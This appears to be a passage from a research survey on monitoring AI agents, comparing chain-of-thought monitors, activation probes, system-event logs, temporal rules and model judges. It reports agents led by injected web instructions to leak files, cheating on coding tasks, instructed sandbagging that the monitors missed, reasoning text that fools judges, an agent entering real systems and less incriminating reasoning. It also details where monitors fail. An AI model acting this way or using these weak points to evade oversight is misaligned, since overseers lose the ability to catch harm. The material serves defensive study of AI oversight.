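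The table compares the AUC of three of their monitors, all based on the same language model. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 |
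| The whole run so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The whole run so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reading the history helps with decomposition attacks because their purpose becomes clear only when the monitor considers the requests together. For prompt injections, the monitor that judged intent did much worse with the full history than a monitor that read only one message. This is probably because the malicious instruction also appeared in the harmless runs, where the agent read it but refused to follow it, so a monitor that reacted to the instruction's content flagged both kinds of run. When the monitor judged the agent's action instead, reading the full history improved its score to 0.99.

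A monitor with a high AUC can still raise the alarm at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues also measured how often the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack, while limiting false alarms to 10 percent of harmless runs. In decomposition attacks, the monitor that judged intent flagged within this window only 17 percent of the time, while the monitor that judged actions, given the same history, did so 43 percent of the time. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that had done no direct harm. These results may not carry over fully to real agents, because a single language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tool results.

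### Chain of thought

Tool calls show what an agent did, but often not why. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that reads only actions should be able to recognise many highly destructive acts. Deliberately poor work is harder for it to recognise, because the same actions could result from an honest mistake. The chain of thought can help to distinguish the two.

Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues as evidence that monitoring an agent's reasoning can work far better than monitoring its actions and outputs. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that monitors did better with access to the chain of thought when the agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls. The paper still relies mainly on actions, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect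 how the model reached its decision.

The usefulness of a chain of thought depends on what the model writes in it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues measured two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They found that several of the most advanced models at the time did well on both.

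OpenAI has since tested GPT-6 Astra with a set of experiments that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. Astra performs a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as a monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. The monitor reads the task and either Astra's chain of thought, Astra's actions, or both. In some experiments, researchers introduce a change, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, the problem has few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps Astra took. In a third group, the monitor judges a measurable property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a programming task.

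The score in these experiments combines recall, *r*, with the false-positive rate, *f*:

score = *r* × (1 − *f*)

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same measure, under the name g-mean². A monitor that catches 90 percent of positive cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of negative ones scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero despite perfect recall, and one that flags each case with 50 percent probability scores 0.25.

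In OpenAI's experiments, monitors that could read the chain of thought scored substantially higher than those limited to actions, and their scores generally improved as the reasoning became longer. Forkast reports that AISI found monitors of GPT-5.6 Sol significantly less reliable when they read only actions than when they read reasoning. OpenAI gave its monitors the question to answer, whereas a monitor in everyday use often has to detect a problem that nobody has described to it.

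The chain of thought has also become less informative. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the decline came from Astra's reasoning being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of equal length, the gap between the two models largely closed in some experiments but remained in two others. In one of those two, which concerned destructive actions, a change to the task altered Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change.

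Reading the actions as well did not make up for the loss, as monitors with the full record also generally scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only actions scored higher on Astra, partly because its final answers more often mentioned the hint or other change that had influenced them. But part of the rise was not a real improvement, since in one experiment the score rose only because Astra concealed a data leak less skilfully than its predecessor.

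This may be partly because Astra can do more without writing anything down. AISI gave models maths problems to answer without written reasoning and measured the difficulty of the problems each model could solve by how long people need to solve them. This time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent completes a harmful task without written reasoning, a monitor can judge it only by its actions.

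Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

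Even a complete record may not reveal intent. When OpenAI instructed models to underperform on a multiple-choice test, the first stage of its production monitor flagged almost none of the cases.

### The model's internal activations

A language model turns text into numbers in order to process it. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on these numbers to recognise, for example, harmful requests. The simplest type, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

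*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *c*)

The *x* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights and *c* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of harm. The developer provides examples labelled harmful or harmless, and a training program adjusts the weights and the constant until the probe's estimates match the labels as closely as possible.

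Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Google DeepMind of probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe had an error rate of 2.6 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model judge, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. These rates are weighted averages in which a false alarm on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

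They also combined the two, using the probe to classify clear cases and pass uncertain ones to the judge. The combination made fewer errors than the judge alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than for better accuracy. Google has used these findings in deploying probes in Gemini. However, the published error rates come from test sets of users' requests, so they do not measure how well a probe would detect harmful actions by an agent.

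Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, fed each recorded agent run into a separate language model and trained a probe on that model's activations. Their method therefore needs only a text log of the run, not the agent's own activations.

Jiao and Anderson first examined three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, using pairs of runs with identical messages and actions. The runs in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. In one run, information had been removed from that description, which made the call unsafe. The guard models' verdicts picked out the unsafe run no better than chance, but a linear readout of their activations ranked up to 94 percent of the pairs correctly. When Jiao and Anderson made the same change to the description of a tool that the agent never called, the readout fell to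 near chance, as it should have.

The guard models did better on pairs in which one run contained openly harmful content, ranking more than 70 percent of them correctly. Inside the models, harmful content and unsafe tool use corresponded to almost unrelated patterns of activations, so a probe trained to detect one detects the other poorly.

Jiao and Anderson tested a linear probe on six benchmarks of agent runs. It had a macro-F1 score of 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to the harmful and harmless classes. But the probe had been trained on other runs from the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson excluded each benchmark from training before testing on it, the probe scored 62.6 and the best guard model 61.1. A more elaborate version of the probe reached 65.7. Most of the probe's original advantage therefore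 depended on training examples similar to the test runs.

Activations do not add information to a complete log, because anyone with the model and the full text could recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. These experiments show that a probe can extract some of the information in a text with much less compute than a model judge, and that a guard model's outputs can fail to reflect distinctions present in its activations.

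### Operating-system and network events

System events add information, such as the effects of a script. AgentSight, a system from Zheng and colleagues, links a model's responses to events on the computer and collects both kinds of record from outside the agent's software. It reads the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the computer encrypts and decrypts it. It takes system events from the core of the operating system and keeps only those caused by the agent or programs it started. A second language model then checks the combined record for actions that do not fit the task.

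In one case study, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file with account information to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another, an agent repeatedly ran a web search with the same faulty arguments, which a simple count of identical tool calls would also have caught. The benefit of system events is clearer in the third case. Six coding agents were working on one project, and the events showed that some were waiting for files others had locked. Separate logs of each agent's tool calls might not have shown the cause of the delay.

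Zheng and colleagues do not report recall or a false-positive rate, and they did not compare the combined record with either half alone on the same runs. It is therefore still unknown how much system events improve detection.

The AgentSight paper reports how much the tool slows an agent down. Claude Code performed three programming tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. Analysing a software project took 132.3 seconds with AgentSight and 128.0 without, writing code took 23.6 and 22.5, and compiling a project took 92.7 and 92.4. The average slowdown was 2.9 percent. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the agent's speed varies and there were only three runs per condition. The average doesn't include the second model's analysis, which runs separately.

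### When extra text makes a monitor worse

Kramár and colleagues tested two model judges on short prompts and on very long ones, which surrounded the harmful request with large amounts of program code. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11 percent of attacks in the short prompts and 55 percent in the long ones. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9 percent in the short prompts and 6 percent in the long ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different attacks, but it suggests that a stronger judge can detect attacks in long texts where a weaker one often misses them.

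A basic linear probe did even worse than Flash Lite, missing 14 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99 percent in long ones. This probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result for a text of several hundred thousand tokens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3 percent of attacks in long prompts. Using the highest score increases the risk of false alarms in longer texts, which contain more passages that could trigger one. Another probe, which used the highest scores of single tokens, flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

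Reasoning text can cause false alarms because it includes ideas that the agent later abandoned. In OpenAI's experiments, the monitor wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating on some programming tasks because the agent's chain of thought contained shortcuts that it had tried and then undone. Pramod and colleagues found a similar problem when they took harmful runs and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. With most of the language models they tried, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these runs, above the 10 percent limit on false alarms.

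Misleading reasoning can also make a failed run look successful. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with 800 runs on web tasks, in which changing only the reasoning text raised by up to 90 percent the rate at which model judges passed failed tasks. A monitor that reads the chain of thought therefore also needs the tool results to check the agent's claims.

A detailed record is of little use if the monitor cannot interpret it. Mohammadi gave every step of the customer-support runs to a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters, which flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs but also all 100 clean ones. Mohammadi did not test this judge with less information, so the result does not show that the detail caused the false alarms.

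One way to avoid overloading a monitor is to select the relevant parts of the log first. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that extracts quotations from the run and then judges only those. Its AUC was 0.95 for decomposition attacks and 0.99 for prompt injections, about the same as the best monitor with the full history. It flagged decomposition attacks at the right time in 50 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for the full-history monitor, but its timing on prompt injections was slightly worse. Pramod and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Arike and colleagues, which found that monitors often do better with less information.

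None of this is a reason to record less, because an operator can give each monitor only the parts of the log it needs. The table shows what each layer can contribute.

| Layer | What it reveals | What it cannot reveal | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The result as the agent presents it, including some visible errors | Skipped checks and any actions that the reply omits | Mohammadi: a judge could not distinguish faulty from clean runs when the reply was the same |
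| Tool calls and results | The actions the agent requested, their order and the responses | The agent's reasons, and effects of scripts that the results do not mention | Mohammadi: a judge told to check each step caught all faults of those types, with no false alarms in 100 clean runs |
| Chain of thought | Plans, doubts and intentions that the model writes down | Anything the model works out without writing it down | OpenAI: monitors with access to reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, though GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's |
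| Activations | Distinctions that a model represents internally but may not express in its verdict | Facts missing from the text, and often kinds of harm absent from the probe's training | Kramár and colleagues: accuracy close to a model judge's at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, for users' requests |
| Operating-system and network events | Programs, files and connections, including the effects of scripts | The purpose of an action and whether anyone authorised it | Zheng and colleagues: three case studies and an average slowdown of 2.9 percent, but no detection rates |

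## How automated monitors score on recorded agent runs

A monitor needs a method for turning a record into a verdict. It can check the record against a written rule, compare it with a learned pattern of normal runs, or pass it to a language model to judge. A short run shows how these methods differ. A purchasing manager asks an agent to get quotes for a new metal bracket from the company's usual suppliers, and the agent takes five steps:

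1. It opens a technical drawing that the company has labelled confidential.
2. It looks up the addresses of two suppliers, Alder and Birch.
3. It asks the manager whether it may send the drawing to Alder, and she agrees.
4. It emails the drawing to Alder.
5. It emails the drawing to Birch.

### Rules over the order of events

Suppose the company adopts a version of Schneider's rule that forbids messages to outsiders after an agent has read a confidential file, unless someone has approved the recipient. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule looks like this:

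□ ∀*r*. ((send(*r*) ∧ ◆ read) → ◆ approved(*r*))

The box □ means "at every step", and ∀*r* means "for every outside recipient *r*". The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "requires", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier step". The whole formula means that if the agent sends *r* a message and has read a confidential file by then, someone must already have approved *r*.

The monitor checks the rule one event at a time. After step 1 it stores the fact that the agent has read a confidential file. Step 2 changes nothing, and step 3 puts Alder on a list of approved recipients. At step 4 the monitor finds Alder on the list and lets the email pass. At step 5 it doesn't find Birch there, so it raises the alarm before the email goes out.

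An approval from last year would still count under this rule, but a stricter version can require one within the past 24 hours. Logics that allow such time limits, as well as variables like *r*, are called metric first-order temporal logics.

The method needs a log that records the order of events, the recipient of each message, the file's label and each approval, plus timestamps if the rule has a time limit. It raises a false alarm if the manager approved Birch by telephone. It misses the leak if the agent types the bracket's dimensions into a supplier's web form and the rule's definition of "send" covers only email. It also cannot check what a message means, so it would not flag an email to Alder that contains false claims about the company.

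### Replaying formal rules on AgentDojo and STAC

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this method on runs that other researchers had recorded. AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. STAC is a set of 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless until the last one.

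Five general rules each required approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. An existing program called MonPoly checked the recorded events against these rules. It needed little computing power, handling at least 52,000 events per second in less than 15 megabytes of memory.

The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a recall of 70.1 percent. They also flagged 36 of the 123 runs without an attack, a false-positive rate of 29.3 percent. In STAC they flagged 347 of the 483 attacks, or 71.8 percent, but STAC contains no harmless runs, so a false-positive rate can't be calculated. Three other checking programs flagged the same number of attacks, which confirms that MonPoly evaluated the rules correctly but doesn't show that the rules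 were good.

In 52 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the last harmful call, and in another 18 percent it came at that call. Earlier legitimate actions may have triggered some of the early alarms, because the rules flagged risky kinds of action whether or not the particular action was harmful.

The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval before every payment flags every payment, whether or not it is part of an attack. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, the rules flagged 97 percent of successful attacks and 79 percent of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 17 percent of successful attacks and 11 percent of harmless runs.

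Results improved when the rule used more of the record. One version flagged a payment only if the recipient's account number had not appeared earlier in the bank's own data, such as a list of past transactions. Compared with flagging all payments, this cut false alarms in the banking tasks from 44 to 24 percent of harmless runs, but recall also fell from 79 to 70 percent. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 such runs by many models, the refined rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only payments that the simpler rule also flags. The refined rule also depends on the bank's data being trustworthy, and outsiders may be able to influence that data.

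Even sorting tool calls into categories caused errors. Kekatos and colleagues sorted them by words in the tools' names. One search term for approvals, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched tools with "slack" in their names, so 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals and suppressed later alarms. Correcting this raised recall in the messaging tasks from 40 to 64 percent.

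### What the benchmarks' records leave out

Kekatos and colleagues searched three sets of recorded runs for the information that temporal rules need. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC attacks and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three sets included real timestamps or the state of files and accounts before and after an action.

Better logging alone would not fix this. In AgentDojo the user writes only one message, at the start, so the user has no chance to approve anything. STAC users write several messages, and about 8 percent of the attacks contain words that grant permission, but these words come before the harmful step in only three attacks.

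In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything, the user gives permission before such a change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench has no attacks, so rules about approval have not yet had a fair test. A fair test would need runs with both attacks and users who can grant or refuse permission. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, an approval number and the state before and after.

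Some products, such as Claude Code, can already log approvals, so the rules might work better there than on AgentDojo, but Kekatos and colleagues did not test this.

### Learned models of normal runs

Anomaly detection needs no written rules. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a small model of normal runs that can check a run for anomalies in a fraction of a second.

The model first turns the task and each step into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A network then reads the steps in order and compresses them into a summary of 128 numbers. From this summary, a second network tries to reconstruct the original steps. It does this well for sequences like those in its training data and badly for unfamiliar ones. Meanwhile, another part of the model compresses the task into 128 numbers as well, so that the model can measure how far the run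 is from the task. Training minimises a combination of two errors:

total error = matching error + 0.5 × reconstruction error

The matching error is small when each task lies closer to its own run than to the runs of other tasks. The model learns from this error whether a plan suits the request, and from the reconstruction error which steps usually follow which. Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal runs and chose the alarm threshold using a separate set of normal and faulty runs.

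In the bracket example, such a model would probably not flag the run. Opening a drawing, looking up suppliers and emailing them are normal steps in a request for quotes, and the email to Birch looks like the email to Alder. The model might flag the missing approval if the agents in its training data always asked before each email, but it would then also flag every run in which the manager had approved both suppliers at once. The log only has to record the task and the ordered steps, but training the model takes thousands of normal runs in the same format.

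Advani made the faulty runs for the test by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal runs. The table shows the results on 1,000 normal and 836 faulty runs. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and it is high only if both are high.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
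| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| Isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | under 1 ms |

Trajectory Guard was about as accurate as the judges and at least 17 times as fast. The speed matters for a monitor that has to check every step before it runs. The accuracy comparison is less informative, because most of the judges were either small models or old ones by 2026, and because many of the inserted steps were out of place but harmless. In one run, an agent helping with a phone contract also checked for scheduled maintenance on a transmission tower. In another, an agent looking up music charts closed the music app halfway through.

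Advani also tested the model on 3,802 faulty runs from a security benchmark and 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Recall was 86 percent on the first set and 92 percent on the second. The test included no normal runs from either source, so these figures don't establish whether the model detected the faults or flagged the runs because their format was unfamiliar. A monitor that flagged every run would have scored 100 percent, as two of the judges did on the 184 logs.

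The monitor's F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten. Advani attributes the drop to the summary, which stays at 128 numbers however long the run is.

### Model judges

A model judge gets a prompt with a definition of unsafe behaviour, the run and the answer format. In the bracket example, it could take into account both that the manager's approval named only Alder and that she had asked for quotes from the usual suppliers, which arguably covers Birch. A temporal rule or a model of normal sequences cannot interpret her words in this way.

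The judge needs the text of the request, the arguments and results of each tool call and, ideally, descriptions of what the tools do. The experiments in the previous section found that the agent's reasoning can help too. The method's weakness is that the verdict may not be sensible or consistent. One judge might flag the email to Birch while another passes it, each with a plausible explanation.

*R-Judge* (2024), an early test, gave 11 language models records of agents at work and asked them to identify safety risks. It called their awareness of risk "far from perfect". Training a model on safety judgements improved its performance significantly, but simple changes to the prompt did not.

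*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applied that lesson on a larger scale. The laboratory generated more than 100,000 runs without running any agent on real tools. For each run, a planning program chose where the risk came from, how the agent could fail, what harm could follow, and whether the agent would handle the risk safely. Language models then wrote the user's request, the agent's replies and the tools' results to fit the plan. Automatic checks discarded about half of the runs, and the laboratory trained several small language models on labelled examples from the rest.

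The AgentDoG paper tested its models on ATBench, a separate set of runs made in the same way as the training data but with tools that did not appear in it. ATBench had 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs, averaging nine turns each. The best AgentDoG model, with 4 billion parameters, classified 92.8 percent of them correctly. GPT-5.2 reached 90.0 percent, and Llama Guard 4, a guard model trained on ordinary conversations, reached 58.1 percent. Llama Guard 4 raised no false alarms but found only 16 percent of the unsafe runs.

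A few months later, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reported results on a version of ATBench with 1,000 runs and more tools. The original AgentDoG model's accuracy fell to 64.0 percent and GPT-5.2's to 69.0 percent. The runs weren't longer than before, so length doesn't explain the drop. The original AgentDoG model mainly raised more false alarms. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 10 percent of safe runs in the smaller set and 61 percent in the larger one. The best of the new AgentDoG models reached 78.4 percent accuracy, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.5 percent and GPT-5.4 at 73.7 percent.

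On R-Judge, by contrast, the strongest models have little room to improve. In the same comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 97.3 percent of its records correctly and GPT-5.4 classified 93.3 percent, while two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, classified 53.7 and 68.4 percent. R-Judge's records average about five turns. The temporal rules of Kekatos and colleagues performed poorly on them, flagging 24 percent of unsafe records and 16 percent of safe ones, because most of the harm is in what the agent writes, such as bad advice or private information.

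The drop on the larger ATBench matters more to a prospective user than the high scores on R-Judge. A provider that chose its monitor based on the first ATBench result would have expected false alarms on one in ten safe runs, but would have got them on six in ten in a new batch of test runs from the same laboratory.

### Finding the step that went wrong

All these scores measure whether a monitor detects that something is wrong with a run. A reviewer with a log of several hundred steps also needs to know which steps to check, and an operator who wants to undo the damage needs to know how far back to go.

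The right answer can be debatable even in a five-step run. The drawing reached Birch at step 5, but the mistake arguably happened at step 3, when the agent asked for approval for only one supplier.

Two studies from 2025 found that language models were bad at locating errors in agent runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent and step responsible. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), people marked the errors in 148 long records of agent runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent at locating and classifying them. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between noticing a failure and locating its source is large. In Advani's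 test, two model judges flagged all 184 failure logs, which came from Who&When.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, tried to close the gap with training. They took successful runs from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web browsing, changed one step in each, and had a language model continue the run from there. Some changes made the agent fail, some made it waste effort, and some made it carry on when the task was impossible or already complete. Because the researchers chose which step to change, they knew where each error was without needing anyone to label it. The dataset, TrajBench, has 31,742 faulty runs and as many normal ones. People who checked 500 of the runs agreed with the recorded error location in 94.5 percent of cases.

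In early trials, models named the right step about 71.5 percent of the time, often without identifying the actual error. Liu and colleagues therefore required a monitor to name the right step and describe the error in words similar to the correct description.

| Monitor | F1 for noticing an error | Right step and description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 70.4% | 5.5% |
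| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 after training on TrajBench | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Training improved both scores, with a much larger gain in locating errors. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the test compares descriptions by their letters rather than their meaning. A model that had never seen TrajBench could find the right step, describe the error correctly in its own words and still fail. No model tested had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest judges of 2026 would do.

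A further experiment shows that locating errors depends more on familiar training examples than detecting them does. Liu and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD without any runs of tasks in simulated physical environments, such as household chores, and then tested it on those tasks. It detected errors almost as well as a version that had trained on them, with an F1 score of 83.1 percent compared with 83.8 percent. But it correctly located and described only 38 percent of the errors, compared with 53 percent for the other version.

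TrajAD is meant to let an agent return to the step before an error and try again. That would work for a faulty calculation or an edited file, if the system keeps earlier versions. It would not help with the emailed drawing, which the agent can't take back.

AgentDoG includes another way to trace a failure. It measures how much each step *i* raises the probability that a language model assigns to the agent's final action *a*:

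Δ*ᵢ* = log *p*(*a* given steps 1 to *i*) − log *p*(*a* given steps 1 to *i* − 1)

A large value suggests the step pushed the agent towards the action. In one example, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei, and a search finds three contacts with that name. The agent assumes the user means a colleague and pays him. AgentDoG's model ranked the search and the mistaken assumption among the three most influential steps. The untrained version of the same model instead included the message confirming the payment, which cannot have caused it. The evidence is a few selected cases, with no count of how often the method finds the right step.

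*AgentDoG* tested its models on naming the kind of failure in unsafe runs, without requiring them to locate it. The best model was right for 32 percent of the runs, and it correctly named the source of the risk for 82 percent. A monitor may therefore identify a malicious web page as the source of the risk and still be wrong about what the agent did in response.

One way to avoid the problem is to judge each step before it happens. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark, TS-Bench, in which the monitor receives the available tools, the history so far and the next tool call, and decides whether the call would be unsafe. Each flag therefore identifies a specific step, but the monitor has no information about later steps when it decides.

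### From test scores to alarms in use

Precision can be far higher on a test set than in use, because test sets contain much more harm than real traffic. AgentDojo had almost 16 successful attacks for every run without an attack. On those two groups alone, the five temporal rules had a precision of 97 percent.

The next table shows the precision several monitors would have at two lower base rates. The false-positive rates for Trajectory Guard and the model judges are approximations derived from their published precision and recall. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors.

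| Monitor and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if half of all runs are harmful | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five temporal rules, AgentDojo | 70% | 29% | 71% | 0.2% |
| Rule on unknown payees, AgentDojo banking | 70% | 24% | 74% | 0.3% |
| Trajectory Guard, runs with inserted steps | 91% | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| AgentDoG, ATBench with 500 runs | 96% | 10% | 91% | 0.9% |
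| AgentDoG, ATBench with 1,000 runs | 89% | 61% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Best AgentDoG 1.5 model, ATBench with 1,000 runs | 76% | 19% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, R-Judge | 96% | 1% | 99% | 9% |

Even the monitor with the best result would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one, and its false-positive rate is based on two or three false alarms among about 270 safe records. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would require tens of thousands of harmless runs, and TrajBench is the only one of these test sets with that many.

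False-positive rates could also be higher or lower in everyday use than in these tests. In a typical safe run in ATBench, the agent meets a malicious instruction or some other risk and handles it well. Most office work involves no such risk, so a monitor might raise fewer false alarms there. But real users also make odd requests and work with tools and file formats that no test designer thought of, which could cause more false alarms. *AgentDoG 1.5* trained its models further on the record formats of two agent products before testing them on runs in those formats.

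Synthetic harm is probably easier to recognise than real harm. When the laboratory generated unsafe runs for AgentDoG, it kept only those in which the failure was visible in the steps after the risk appeared. That is sensible for a test, which needs labels people can verify, but it excludes cases like the deleted backup in the disk-space run, where the log did not contain the decisive fact that no other copy existed. Runs in these tests are also short. ATBench runs average nine turns, whereas the simulated break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra mentioned earlier took a median of about 15 hours.

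Another problem is that language models made many of the labels. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and a QwQ model, voted on whether each of the 500 runs in the first ATBench was safe. GPT-5.2 was then scored against labels it had helped to make, which may have inflated its score of 90 percent. QwQ-32B, tested as a judge, found only 28 percent of the unsafe runs. Where all four models agreed, people checked a fifth of the labels and confirmed every one. The models disagreed on the other 227 runs, 45 percent of the set. Two human reviewers examined each of these, and a third decided when they differed.

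## Why the same action can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another

Two reviewers may disagree about a run because one of them judged it badly, or because the record lacks a fact needed to settle the disagreement. The record of the disk-space run lacked such a fact. The decisive step was a command to delete the folder "old_exports", and the right verdict on an identical command can differ from one setting to another.

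In a harmless version, the administrator only wants to free disk space and has told the agent that it may delete the folder. The company keeps a second copy in another building, and nobody ever needs the files again. The table changes one of these facts at a time.

| Fact | What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The standing instructions tell the agent to ask before deleting backups, and it does not ask | Overreach, although the company loses nothing |
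| Intention | The administrator wants to destroy records that auditors have requested | Misuse by the administrator |
| State of the environment | There is no second copy | A reckless deletion, although the administrator allowed it |
| Consequence | The second copy proves unreadable when the database fails a month later | A serious loss, although the decision was reasonable at the time |

A log can record that an action was authorised, but a user's approval is often weak evidence of authorisation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a request to run a clearly dangerous command appeared partway through each session, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it.

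A program can also record the state of the environment in the log by checking it at the right moment, for example by querying the company's inventory of backups just before a deletion. Intention never appears in a log directly, so a monitor has to infer it.

The consequences of an agent's actions mostly appear after the run, so identifying them requires later records. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who heads the monitoring company Coralogix, calls the consequence of an action the most important signal. His company links agents' tool calls to the system failures, reversals and human corrections that follow. This helps find damage, but it is a poor way to judge a single decision, because an agent can exceed its authority without causing damage, and a reasonable decision can end badly.

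### Four kinds of hard case

Security work is hard to classify because a tester looking for weaknesses in a company's network runs the same commands as an intruder. The two differ in whether they have the owner's permission and in what they target. Help Net Security mentions a Gemini agent that entered three real systems after a configuration error gave it internet access during a controlled security test.

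*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents distinguish how risky a task looks from whether it is authorised. It uses 1,000 groups of four tasks that share tools and a workflow but differ in how risky they look and whether the agent may do them. GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action in 99.5 percent of the tasks that looked routine but were off limits, but completed only 28.7 percent of those that looked risky but were authorised. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without the usual safety training avoided the forbidden action in only 66.4 percent of the first kind but completed 90.2 percent of the second. Agents left some tasks uncompleted because they lacked the skill, and the study tested agents, not monitors.

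A smaller test in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) points to a similar weakness in a monitor called AgentWatcher. When outside text the agent had read agreed with the user's request, the monitor flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions.

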